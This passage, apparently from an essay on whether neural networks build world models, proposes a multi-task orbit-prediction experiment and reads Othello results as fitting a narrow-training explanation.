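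An experiment could help decide between these readings. Researchers could train one network to predict only positions, and another on the same orbits to also predict several other quantities, such as speed, energy and the time until the planet is closest to its sun. They would then use a few examples to teach both networks to predict forces. If only the second network generalized according to Newton's law, the first network's failure would be due to its narrow training task. If neither did, training on several tasks would not be enough, at least for that kind of network.

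The Othello results fit the narrow reading. A network that only has to output a legal next move doesn't need to represent much of the board, just as an agent with one-step goals doesn't need a world model. A player that had to steer the game towards many different positions would need a model of how each move changes the board. Even then, the theorem about agents would not show whether that player could recognize the same game on a board with different colours.
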